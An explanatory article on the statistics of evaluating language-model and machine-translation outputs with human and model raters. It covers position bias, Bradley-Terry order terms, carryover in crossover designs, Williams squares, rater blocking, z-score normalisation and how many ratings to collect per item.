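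Showing A on the left in half of all comparisons is not enough to cancel position effects if raters differ in them. Suppose one rater always picks the left-hand answer and sees A there in 30 of 40 comparisons. Another has no position effect, picks A half the time, and sees A on the left in 10 of 40. A is on the left in half of the 80 comparisons, but its expected share of the wins is 62.5 percent. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models as judges, makes the same point and defines balance within each judge and each pair of outputs. For the company, this means putting A first on ten of each rater's 20 prompts.

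### An order term in the Bradley-Terry model

Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, applies their version to chess, where the player with the white pieces moves first. With slightly different symbols, it is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta x$$

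Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the logarithms of the strengths of A and B, and $x$ is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. The order term $\beta$ is the log-odds that the first of two equally good outputs wins. If the first output wins 86 percent of such comparisons, $\beta$ is $\log(0.86/0.14)$, or 1.815.

Now suppose A is better than B by 0.5 on this scale. Without an order effect, A would win 62.2 percent of the votes. With an order term of 1.815, A wins 91.0 percent when it comes first and 21.2 percent when it comes second, an average of 56.1 percent. Counterbalancing gives both models the same advantage from going first, but the order effect still reduces A's lead over an even split from 12.2 percentage points to 6.1.

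The lead shrinks because a strong position effect leaves fewer votes for quality to decide. In the Bradley-Terry model, a small gain in strength raises the chance of winning by that gain times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current chance. This multiplier is 0.25 at 50 percent but only 0.12 at 86 or 14 percent. For models of nearly equal strength, averaging over both orders therefore shrinks the apparent difference by a factor of

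$$\frac{(0.5+d)(0.5-d)}{0.25} = 1-4d^2$$

Counterbalancing reduces the variance by the same factor. In the example the factor is 0.48, and an analyst who fits a model without an order term to the averaged votes would estimate the strength difference at 0.245 instead of 0.5. At a first-place share of 55 percent, the shrinkage is 1 percent, which few studies could detect.

Liu and colleagues derived this factor and tested it on judgments by language models. On one dataset, they estimated position effects and model strengths from 594 prompts, then used 198 other prompts to estimate how strongly each judge responded to quality, with and without the order term. Leaving out the term reduced the estimate by almost exactly the predicted factor (the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios correlated at 0.99 across 15 judges). Showing every pair in both orders and averaging did not eliminate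 the reduction. The median judge kept 93 percent of its estimated response to quality, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54 percent. Because all the judges were models, the test supports the formula for people only to the extent that their position effects also add a constant to the log-odds.

If the company's users will also choose between two answers in random order, 56.1 percent correctly forecasts how often they will pick A's. But it understates how much better A's answers are, and it isn't comparable with a win rate from a study with a weaker position effect. The shrinkage does not reverse the ranking of two models when the same raters judge both in a balanced design. Rankings are less reliable when a study combines judges with different position effects or when the presentation orders are unbalanced. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 test prompts, Liu and colleagues found that the order term moved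 GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, which agreed with human votes.

An order term corrects the size of the estimated difference, but it doesn't restore the information lost to position. If raters choose the first answer 86 percent of the time, a counterbalanced study needs about 2.1 times as many ratings to detect a small difference as a study with no position effect. A study with random order also needs about 2.1 times as many if the analyst includes the order term, but about 4.3 times as many if the analyst ignores the positions. Weakening the position effect, for example by making raters read both answers before they vote, could therefore help more than any adjustment.

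Many rankings rely on random order alone. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the code-completion platform with the 86 percent share, randomised which completion appeared on top and recorded the positions, but fitted a Bradley-Terry model without an order term. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,038 votes on data analyses by AI agents. It left the order term out of its leaderboard but included one in its regressions on features such as the number of charts. An order term is easy to fit, and the standard package described in CRAN's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) offers it as an option.

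*Who can we trust?*, a 2026 paper on juries of language models, instead makes the two orders' probabilities symmetrical before fitting the strengths, which leaves the shrinkage in place. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) corrects model judges by multiplying the odds in favour of the first output by a constant, chosen so that each position wins half the time. This subtracts a constant from the log-odds of every comparison, as the order term does. The method requires the judge's probabilities, but a human rater normally gives only a choice.

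### When position depends on the model or its quality

The order term adds the same amount to the log-odds for the first item in every comparison. Glickman doubts that the advantage is constant in chess, where strong players may make better use of the first move, and lets it vary with the average strength of the two players. The evidence from 11,802 decisive games between masters was inconclusive, though the advantage may rise slightly among the strongest players. In a rating study, the order effect might be larger for long answers, because tired raters may not reach the second one.

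In a Bradley-Terry model with a constant order term, order changes win rates less when one model is much stronger. With an order term of 1 on the log-odds scale, the first of two equal outputs wins 73 percent of the time and the second 27 percent. A model that is stronger by 4 wins 99 percent of the time in first place and 95 percent in second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias as a judge almost disappeared when the models were unequal, but this is not evidence against a constant order term.

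The assumption fails if some raters vote for the first answer without reading either. Suppose 72 percent of votes are of this kind and the rest depend only on quality. Equal outputs again give the first place 86 percent. If A's strength advantage is 0.5, A wins 89.4 percent of votes in first place and 17.4 percent in second, which averages to 53.4 percent. Adding an order term raises the estimated strength difference, but only to 0.29 instead of 0.5. The analyst can't detect this error from two models' votes, since a strength difference and an order term can always fit two win rates perfectly. A very weak third model would reveal it, because that model would still win 72 percent of the votes in first place, whereas the order-term model predicts a share near zero.

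Position can also favour one model more than the other. For example, A's answers may open with a confident summary that persuades raters only when they read it first. If A and B are equally strong but first place adds 0.6 to A's log-odds and only 0.2 to B's, A wins 64.6 percent of votes when it comes first and 45.0 percent when it comes second. Fitting the order-term model gives a strength difference of 0.2 (half the gap between the two advantages) and an order term of 0.4. Averaging the votes also puts A ahead. No number of ratings of these two models can separate this interaction from a real difference in quality. With three or more models compared in every order, the analyst can estimate each model's strength in first place and in second place. The two rankings may differ, and the company has to decide which one matches the way people will use the models.

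### Scoring one output after another

If the company's raters score outputs one at a time, half of them could score A's answer first and the other half B's. Medical researchers call this a *two-period crossover*. Balancing the order this way still cannot remove a position effect that favours one model.

Let $D$ be A's true lead over B, and let $t$ be the general change in scores from the first answer to the second, for example because raters grow stricter. Let $c_A$ be the carryover from A's answer into the next score, and $c_B$ the carryover from B's. Raters who see A first record an average lead for A of $D-t-c_A$. Those who see B first record $D+t+c_B$. The average of the two is

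$$D+\frac{c_B-c_A}{2}$$

Balancing the order cancels the general change $t$, and also cancels carryover if it is equal for both models. If carryover differs, half of the difference remains, however many raters there are. Liu and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* for survey experiments in which the effects vary from person to person.

If a contrast effect makes each answer lower the next score in proportion to its own quality, two equally good models lower it by the same amount, and the estimated lead is correctly zero. When A is better, the contrast exaggerates its lead. Other kinds of carryover can create a false lead between equally good models. Suppose A's long answers tire the raters and lower the next score by 0.2 points, while B's short ones have no such effect. With balanced order, B comes second in half the pairs, so A gets a false lead of 0.1 points.

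Medical trials try to prevent carryover with a *washout period*, a gap during which the first drug leaves the body. The company could similarly put a break or unrelated prompts between the two answers. But some carryover lasts longer than any practical gap. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, a page from a course on clinical trials, gives the example of two educational tests, one of which teaches people more than the other. In the same way, a rater who learns the inheritance tax rules from A's thorough answer can then spot the mistakes in B's, while B's vague answer gives no such help with A's. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, note that researchers usually can't verify in advance that carryover is equal, and they recommend these designs only where practical constraints require them.

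Testing for unequal carryover afterwards is unreliable. The test adds each rater's two scores and compares the totals between raters who saw A first and raters who saw B first. Adding the scores doubles the effect of a rater's leniency, which subtracting them would remove. With the invented variances from the company's 400-rating example, and five raters always seeing A first and five always B, the estimated carryover difference has a standard error of 0.65 points. If each rater sees A first on half of the prompts, leniency cancels and the standard error falls to 0.24. Even then, the difference would have to be about 0.67 points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and a difference that large would bias the estimated lead by 0.34 points.

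Analysts of medical trials used to apply the test anyway. If it found unequal carryover, they used only the first-period results. Otherwise, they pooled both periods. Peter Freeman exposed the flaws of this two-stage procedure in 1989, and Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complains that it was still in use more than 30 years later. Liu and Zhang calculated its performance for a survey of 453 people about government spending. Its 95 percent confidence intervals would contain the true effect only 92 percent of the time when carryover was equal, and 43 percent of the time when carryover differed by 0.19 points on a three-point scale.

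Liu and Zhang recommend instead calculating how large a carryover difference would make a significant result non-significant. As a multiple of the estimated effect, this is $2(1-1.96/t)$, where $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error. If the company estimates A's lead at 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.12, a carryover difference of 0.33 points in A's favour would be enough. The company's own test could reliably detect only differences about twice that size, so the company would need another reason to believe that carryover is nearly equal. In eight published papers that Liu and Zhang examined, the estimated carryover difference averaged 0.35 times the effect, and the difference needed to remove significance averaged 1.17 times the effect.

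### Williams squares

With more than two models, an ordinary Latin square puts each model in each position equally often, but it doesn't necessarily balance which model comes straight after which. In the square ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC, for example, B comes straight after A three times, and C never comes straight after A. If D's answers are so good that they lower the next model's score by 0.4 points, A loses 0.3 points on average because it follows D in three of the four orders, and the other models lose nothing.

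Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, described squares that balance the neighbours too. Four conditions need only four orders:

| Order | First to second | Second to third | Third to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1243 | 1→2 | 2→4 | 4→3 |
| 2314 | 2→3 | 3→1 | 1→4 |
| 3421 | 3→4 | 4→2 | 2→1 |
| 4132 | 4→1 | 1→3 | 3→2 |

In a balanced square for four conditions, each condition appears once in each position and immediately follows every other condition exactly once. To build the square, the experimenter starts with the row 1243 and adds 1 to every number to get the next row, with 4 becoming 1. The steps between neighboring numbers in the first row are +1, +2 and −1, and −1 is the same as +3 when the numbers wrap around. Every row has the same three steps, and because they all differ, each of the 12 possible ordered pairs occurs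 only once.

A Williams design uses one Latin square for an even number of conditions and two for an odd number, so ten models need ten orders and seven need 14. The number of raters should be a multiple of the number of orders. R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* describes a function that produces the squares.

A Williams square spreads carryover but doesn't fully remove it. In the example with D's excellent answers, A, B and C each lose 0.1 points, because each follows D in one order out of four. D never follows itself and loses nothing, so its lead over the others is 0.1 points too large. In general, the gap between two models' averages is off by the difference in their carryover divided by the number of models.

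Williams intended experimenters to estimate the carryover and adjust for it. Another solution is a *strongly balanced* design, in which each condition follows itself as often as it follows any other. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* constructs one by repeating the last condition in each row of a Williams square. For two models, the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA together form a strongly balanced design in which each rater scores both models twice. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, allow each treatment its own carryover term only in strongly balanced designs.

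Strong balance is easier to achieve in a rating study than in many medical trials, since a model can follow itself by answering a new prompt. However, it balances only the influence of the item immediately before, and it assumes that this influence is the same whatever comes next. Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects* uses the term "complex carryover" for influence that depends on the next item. For example, a brilliant answer might lower the rating of a mediocre answer that follows it, but not of another brilliant one. Two models then have four separate carryover effects (A into A, A into B, B into A and B into B), and strong balance no longer guarantees that they cancel.

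### What a swap test measures

A swap test shows the same two outputs in both orders and checks whether the judge picks the same one each time. *LLM Comparative Assessment* explains that reversing the order should not affect an unbiased judge's choice. This holds for a judge who always gives the same verdict when shown the same outputs in the same order, but people often don't, especially when the outputs are close in quality.

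Suppose a rater compares two equally good outputs twice, without remembering the first choice. If the order stays the same, the rater agrees with the earlier choice by picking the first output both times or the second output both times. The probability is

$$(0.5+d)^2+(0.5-d)^2=0.5+2d^2$$

If the order is reversed, agreement means picking the first output once and the second output once. The probability is

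$$2(0.5+d)(0.5-d)=0.5-2d^2$$

A rater with no preference between two responses and no position effect changes their choice in half of the swap tests. Someone who saw only that 50 percent figure might wrongly blame the order. Repeating the comparison in the same order shows how much of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. If such a rater instead picks the first response 86 percent of the time, expected agreement is 76 percent on a repeat and 24 percent on a swap. The difference reflects the position effect and equals $4d^2$, where $d$ is the share of first-place choices minus one half. With a share of 55 percent, expected agreement is 50.5 percent on a repeat and 49.5 percent on a swap.

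The repeat test is an inefficient way to find a small average position effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that raters pick the first output 55 percent of the time, the company would need about 39,000 repeated pairs and as many swapped ones. Counting how often the first output wins in a counterbalanced study would take only about 800 ratings. Repeats are more useful for finding position effects that cancel out across raters. If half of the raters pick the left-hand answer 70 percent of the time and the other half pick the right-hand one 70 percent of the time, the overall count is even, but raters still agree with their own earlier choices 58 percent of the time on a repeat and 42 percent on a swap.

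Some studies accept a verdict only if it stays the same when the order is reversed. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) had language models judge pairs of research ideas in both orders and used only the pairs with a consistent winner to estimate strengths. It reported the other pairs separately as comparisons the judge could not resolve. It also counted each pair once, since treating the two orders as independent would double the apparent sample size.

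For inconsistent judges such as people, this filter has a side effect. If the two judgments are independent and follow the order-term model, the log-odds that a surviving verdict favours A are

$$(\theta_A-\theta_B+\beta)+(\theta_A-\theta_B-\beta)=2(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

The filter cancels the position effect completely but doubles the estimated strength difference. In the earlier example, A would win 73.1 percent of the surviving comparisons, compared with 62.2 percent without a position effect, and the filter would discard 74 percent of the pairs. An analyst can correct the doubling by halving the estimate, but fitting an order term to all the votes avoids both the doubling and the loss of data.

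## What re-analysis of existing ratings shows

The savings calculated so far depend on invented variances. Realistic estimates require real ratings, preferably from an archive in which several people judged every output. An analyst can simulate many smaller studies by sampling from such an archive and see how much their results differ. Most of this evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have compared systems in yearly human evaluations.

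### A translation archive with three ratings of every output

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators judge 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems on the same 181 documents. One "system" in each language pair was a human translator. Raters saw one translation at a time, marked each error and classed it as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into a score. For each document, the same three raters, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated every system's translation. This produced nearly 140,000 ratings of segments, which are usually single sentences.

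Riley and colleagues had three ratings of every translation, so they could simulate studies that collect only one. For most comparisons, they drew 250 studies per design, in groups of 50 that used the same documents and differed only in who rated which translation. They then measured how often a repeat of a study would support its conclusions. An ordered pair of simulated studies is stable if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. *Stable ranking probability* is the share of ordered pairs that are stable.

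Stable ranking probability is a strict measure because a repeat of the study counts as a failure if even one significant difference reverses. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, so there can be many such differences. If a study found 20 close but significant differences, and each had an independent 97 percent chance of repeating, the stable ranking probability would be 54 percent. Riley and colleagues wanted this strictness because ordinary rank correlations depend mostly on easy comparisons. For example, the worst German system averaged 2.96 error points per segment, which makes it easy to separate from the better ones. Three of those averaged between 1.16 and 1.18 and are much harder to rank against each other.

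A study with no significant differences automatically counts as stable, so a design could score better just because it has less statistical power. However, Riley and colleagues tried about a dozen other measures, including average correlations, and all of them favoured the same designs.

### Giving all versions of a document to one rater

Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning translations to raters. In all of them, every system translated the same documents, so the difficulty of the documents cancels. The designs differ in which of the rater terms from the earlier equation also cancel:

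| Grouping | What each rater gets | General leniency | Reactions to particular documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any mix of translations | Remains | Remain |
| System-balanced | Equally many from each system, possibly of different documents | Cancels | Remain |
| Same-rater | Every system's version of each assigned document | Cancels | Cancel |

Compared with no grouping, same-rater grouping, which Riley and colleagues call pseudo-side-by-side, roughly doubled the stable ranking probability for German and was much better for Chinese at every number of documents. System-balanced grouping achieved a large part of this improvement but was generally below same-rater grouping. Differences in rater leniency therefore cause much of the instability in rankings when nobody controls the assignment, and raters' reactions to particular documents add to it. Raters' preferences for particular systems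 remain under all three designs.

These results probably overstate how well a study would repeat in practice. The compared studies used the same documents, so the choice of documents could not make their results differ. They also drew on the same few raters, and about a third of the time a document went to the same rater in both studies, which made those ratings identical. Both effects apply to all three groupings, so they affect the comparison between designs less than the absolute level of stability.

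Resampling also can't show whether grouping changes how people rate. Every rater in the archive had judged all the systems' translations of their assigned documents, so even the simulated studies without grouping contain ratings from people who had seen the competing translations. If the first version of a document affects how a rater judges the next, that effect is present in all three designs. The doubling in stability comes entirely from which raters scored which translations.

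Riley and colleagues also caution that their raters were experts who do this kind of marking regularly, and that the results may differ for untrained raters, other tasks or other scoring methods. A stable ranking can still be wrong. If every rater overlooked mistranslations in fluent prose, repeated studies would produce the same wrong winner.

### Uneven workloads

Many rating platforms let fast workers take as many items as they like. When Riley and colleagues varied how evenly the work was spread among raters, even workloads gave more stable rankings for German, but very uneven workloads gave more stable rankings for Chinese.

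They attribute this to differences in how the raters agreed. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. When two raters ranked the systems on a single document, tau averaged 0.29 for Chinese and 0.40 for German. Over all the documents that two raters shared, it was 0.85 for Chinese and 0.69 for German. The Chinese raters disagreed more about individual documents, but most of that disagreement averaged out, and any one of them would have produced a similar overall ranking. The German raters seem to have had more lasting preferences among the systems, so it was riskier to have one person do most of the rating. Part of the gap in overall agreement may also come from chance error, which is larger in the German rankings because two German raters shared only about 26 or 52 documents, while two Chinese raters from the same group shared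 about 90.

This explains why uneven workloads did little harm in Chinese, but not why they helped. Every translation still got one rating, so random disagreements about single documents should average out equally well whether workloads are even or uneven. The benefit may come partly from the simulation. The Chinese archive has two sets of documents with three raters each, and in the most uneven studies one person rated nearly all of each set. There are only nine ways to choose the main rater for each set, so about one pair of studies in nine would have been almost identical and therefore stable. Riley and colleagues recommend even workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement, and the Chinese result is a weak reason to use uneven workloads instead.

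### Correcting for leniency afterwards

If a study did not block by rater, an analyst can try to remove leniency from the finished data. The usual method is to convert each rater's scores to *z-scores* by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. The subtraction removes general leniency, and the division removes differences in how much of the scale each rater uses.

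In simulations by Riley and colleagues, z-scores helped most in poorly designed studies. They made ungrouped studies considerably more stable and, for Chinese, could make them as stable as studies with same-rater grouping. In studies that already had same-rater grouping and even workloads, the gain was modest for Chinese and quite small for German when there were many documents. Adjusting only the raters' averages worked slightly less well than z-scores in the ungrouped studies. A third method, which gave more weight to raters who found more errors, helped little. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because the largest gains occur in studies that don't follow their other recommendations.

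Z-scores work only if the raters have judged comparable material. Suppose the company uses split raters, with five people scoring only A and five scoring only B. Subtracting each rater's average gives every rater an average of zero, so A and B tie exactly, however much better A is. A less extreme imbalance shrinks the difference. If half of the raters give a share $p$ of their ratings to A and the other half give the same share to B, subtracting the averages multiplies A's lead by

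$$4p(1-p)$$

When three quarters of each person's ratings go to one model, model A keeps only 75 percent of its lead. Estimating the rater and model effects together avoids this shrinkage, as long as each rater has judged both models.

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found a related problem in the official rankings of a yearly translation competition. The organisers had begun to show raters whole documents so that they could judge sentences in context. A rating task held only about 100 segments, and documents often had more than ten segments, so a task often could not include all the systems. In one 2019 contest with 13 systems, the most frequently included system appeared in 51 tasks but shared only 23 to 31 of them with each other system. A translation's z-score therefore depended on which other translations were in the same task. In Knowles's example, a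 raw score of 50 becomes 0.39 in a task where the other scores are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 where they are 25, 75 and 100.

To see how much this mattered, Knowles removed the human translations' scores from 46 past rankings and recalculated the z-scores of the machine systems. If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, the systems should have kept their order. The groups of systems separated by significant differences changed in 12 of the 25 rankings that used whole documents, but in only one of the 21 that used separate sentences, where nearly every task included every system.

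Removing scores also shrinks the data, so Knowles tried lowering the human translations' scores instead. In the 2020 English-German contest, dividing them by 1.5 made the AFRL system significantly better than the PROMT_NMT system. Dividing them by 2 made PROMT_NMT significantly better instead, although neither system's raw scores had changed. The organisers' software worsened the problem in some contests by treating each task as a separate rater, so the scores of a person who completed three tasks were compared with three different averages.

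Knowles suggests rating all systems on the same documents, and perhaps giving every rater a common set of items to estimate that rater's leniency. Both are forms of blocking. Without blocking, z-scores can correct for differences between raters only to the extent that the raters happened to see similar mixtures of outputs.

### One rating per output or several

With a fixed budget, a company can collect one rating per answer, or several ratings per answer on fewer prompts. Riley and colleagues compared one rating per translation with two ratings per translation on half as many documents. For this comparison they drew new documents for each study, because if the studies had shared documents, those with two ratings per translation would have had more identical ratings in common. One rating per translation gave consistently more stable results in both languages.

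The earlier equation for a rating predicts this. Suppose each model gets $T$ ratings in total and each answer gets $K$ of them, with same-rater grouping. Leaving aside preferences for particular models, which depend on the number of raters, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

$$\frac{2}{T}\left(K\sigma^2_{MP}+\sigma^2_e\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{MP}$ is the variance of the models' strengths and weaknesses on particular prompts, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the residual variance. Collecting more ratings per answer ($K$) leaves fewer prompts, so the first term grows with $K$ while the second does not change. With the company's invented variances of 0.15 and 0.30, going from one rating to two raises the total variance by a third. A second rating may still be worthwhile if suitable prompts are scarce or expensive.

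Research on other kinds of ratings seems to support the opposite view. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated model comparisons on seven datasets and found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness.

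The conflict mostly arises because these simulations compare imaginary models that predict how people would label an item, rather than models whose outputs people rate. The better model is the one whose predictions match the human labels more closely. If the aim is to match the whole spread of opinion about an item, one label gives almost no information about that spread. Pandita and colleagues used 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled for safety by 123 people. When they compared distributions of labels, they detected a worse model with 1,000 ratings, using 100 for each of ten conversations. On a set of social media comments, they scored models by whether the predictions matched the most common label, and one rating per comment was the best choice.

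The way Pandita and colleagues built the worse model also favours more ratings per item. They randomly changed a fixed fraction of the better model's responses, so the worse model had no strengths or weaknesses specific to certain items. In the formula above, this is close to setting $\sigma^2_{MP}$ to zero, which removes the main reason for using more prompts. Real language models do have such strengths and weaknesses, so the result from Riley and colleagues is more relevant for choosing between two of them on average ratings.

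Pandita and colleagues also found evidence outside translation that analysts need to track who gave each rating. They ran the same simulations on the safety data twice, once drawing whole raters with all their labels and once drawing labels for each conversation separately, as if each came from a new person. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they kept each rater's labels together and 0.019 when they did not. In the social media data, the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments. Accounting for these batches in the simulation raised the smallest tested budget that gave a significant difference in accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. The models are simulated, and the exact figures depend on how much worse Pandita and colleagues made one of them. But the effect is in the same direction as in the earlier calculation for the company, where a t-test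 that ignored raters produced five times too many false positives.

### How much of the variation comes from the translations

Pairing on prompts can reduce only the variation that comes from the outputs, which may be a small part of the total variation in human ratings. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, used repeated ratings of the same translations to separate differences between translations from variation due to the rater, including bias, taste and mood. Differences between translations made up 23 percent of the variance in crowdworkers' ratings of translations into English. In professionals' ratings, they made up 10 percent for Chinese to English and 53 percent for English to German.

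These shares roughly limit how much prompt pairing can reduce the variance when different people rate the two systems. Two such ratings have only the source text in common, so their correlation cannot be much higher than the share of variance that comes from the translations. For the crowdworkers, pairing would cut the variance by at most about 23 percent, which is equivalent to collecting 1.3 times as many ratings. For professionals judging Chinese-to-English translations, the limit is about 10 percent. Having the same rater judge both systems can remove some of the remaining variance, but the figures do not show how much.

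Wei and colleagues also examined 4,004 of Microsoft's comparisons between two systems, with about 600 ratings per system on a scale from 0 to 100. For most language pairs, fewer than half of the comparisons were significant. In English to German, the median difference was 0.7 points, but differences had to reach about 3.5 points before nearly all were significant. Their test treats the two systems' ratings as unrelated, so a paired design and analysis might have made more of the comparisons significant. But they estimate that half of the past comparisons would reach significance reliably only with at least twice as many ratings, and for ratings like the crowdworkers', pairing by prompt alone helps much less than doubling the number of ratings.

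They recommend checking the results at three planned points, with a stricter significance threshold at each, and stopping early if the answer is clear or seems unlikely to become clear. In simulations, this achieved the same average power with 990 ratings as a fixed-size study with 1,200. A company can combine early stopping with blocking, as long as each batch contains complete blocks.

Documents can serve as blocks even when a study has only one system. In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the average score that one rater would give a whole test set from ratings of 5 to 50 percent of it. Choosing segments from each document in proportion to its length, rather than entirely at random, lowered the average error by 8 percent for English to German and 14 percent for Chinese to English. Adding an adjustment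 based on automatic quality scores raised the reductions to 14 and 23 percent.

A more elaborate scheme that took more segments from documents that seemed to vary more did worse than random choice, because its estimates of that variation were poor. These results concern the error in one system's score. When two systems are compared on the same segments, pairing already cancels much of the difference in difficulty between documents, so the extra gain would probably be smaller.

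### Pairing on automatically scored tests

Tests with automatic scoring have no raters, so researchers can measure the effect of shared prompts separately and on a much larger scale. Miller recommended pairing for such tests, but the correlations of 0.37 to 0.64 in Miller's sample report are for two fictional models. Miller's real measurements are from tests with related questions, including the reading test mentioned earlier and a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 mathematics questions as independent made the standard error too small by nearly half. If the company translates its prompts into several languages, it should treat all versions of one prompt as a block.

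Sida Wang measured the effect of pairing directly in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. A model that answers a share $p$ of questions correctly has a variance of $p(1-p)$ per question. For two models of similar ability, Wang found that on most tests

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)\approx\mathrm{Var}(A)=p(1-p)$$

Pairing roughly halves the variance of the difference. By the earlier formula, the rule therefore implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' scores on the same questions.

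Wang compares the effects of pairing and of averaging repeated answers on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaging repeated answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaging repeated answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

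Pairing alone or averaging many attempts alone lowers the standard error by about a third, but together they lower it by two thirds or more because they remove different halves of the variance. Wang found that models' chances of success cluster near 0 and 1, so most questions are either easy or hard for a given model. In the distribution that fits this pattern, half of a model's variance comes from differences between questions and half from randomness in its answers. If exactly the same questions were hard for both models, pairing would remove the first half, averaging would remove the second, and no error would be left. The remaining error of 1 to 2 percent reflects questions that suit one model better than the other.

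Combining pairing with averaging also made the difference between two training runs easier to detect on 500 software tasks. In an unpaired analysis, the difference was indistinguishable from chance. It was 1.7 standard errors with pairing, and 3.5 after also averaging over five successive versions of each model. Wang's rule has exceptions. For example, on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, two models' scores are closer to independent.

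In Miller's example, a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Scoring two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the model's average score by a third, and scoring four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Averaging answers also makes pairing more effective. If two models have the same chance of success as each other on every question, the correlation between their question scores rises from the one third calculated earlier for single answers to one half with two answers each and two thirds with four.

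The company cannot assume a correlation of 0.5 for human ratings. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, where models that learned from similar data tend to fail the same questions. A request for a birthday greeting is not difficult in the same way, and a rater's score may depend more on the tone of each answer than on the prompt. If different people rate the two answers, their disagreements lower the correlation further, as in the translation ratings that Wei and colleagues examined. If the same person rates both, the correlation could exceed 0.5, as it does in the company's invented example.

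Averaging repeated answers also suits automatic tests much better than human evaluations, where someone has to rate every extra answer. The formula that favours one rating per answer also favours one answer per prompt, unless the company has run out of prompts. Unlike an automatic scorer, a rater who reads several answers from one model to the same prompt may judge the later ones against the earlier ones.

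The company could estimate its own correlation in a pilot, but a small pilot gives only a rough figure. If the correlation were 0.5 in a pilot with 50 prompts, each with a different rater who scored both answers, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.68. Pairing would reduce the variance by somewhere between a quarter and two thirds.

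## Experiments on showing answers together or one at a time

The translation archive shows how the assignment of raters affects the results, but every rater in it saw one translation at a time, so it can't show the effect of the display. Experimenters measure that effect by having people judge the same outputs under different displays. Showing two answers on one screen might make judgments more consistent, because the rater judges both in the same mood. It might also change which answer the rater prefers, by drawing attention to differences that are otherwise easy to miss.

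Whether raters see answers together is a separate design choice from whether they score each answer or choose between them. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three reviewers saw two pieces of writing for the same task side by side, in random order, but scored each one separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The paper calls this pointwise evaluation because each piece got its own scores. An experiment that compares scores for answers shown alone with choices between two answers shown together changes both the display and the type of response, so it can't show which change caused a difference in the results.

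### The same translators in three formats

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compares three formats, each differing from the previous one in a single way. In the pointwise format, professional translators saw one translation and marked each error with its type and severity. In side-by-side error marking, they did the same with two translations at once. In side-by-side ranking, they marked no errors and only said whether one translation was better than the other, much better or about the same. The study used 377 Chinese-to-English segments and 104 English-to-German segments, with five pairs of systems of similar quality in each language pair. Each document had the same three translators in all three formats, so differences between translators can't explain differences between formats.

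Song and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. They counted each translator's verdict on a pair as a win for one side, a win for the other or a tie, and calculated

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement among the translators and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were distributed at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

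| Measure | Language pair | Pointwise error marking | Side-by-side error marking | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha | English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Shared errors marked in both translations | Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked in both translations | English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties | Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
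| Ties | English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Agreement was higher in both side-by-side formats, but much higher only for English–German error marking. Even there, the translators disagreed nearly two thirds as often as they would by chance, partly because the systems were hard to tell apart. Agreement in the ranking format was almost the same as in pointwise error marking, so showing two translations together isn't enough by itself to make experts agree.

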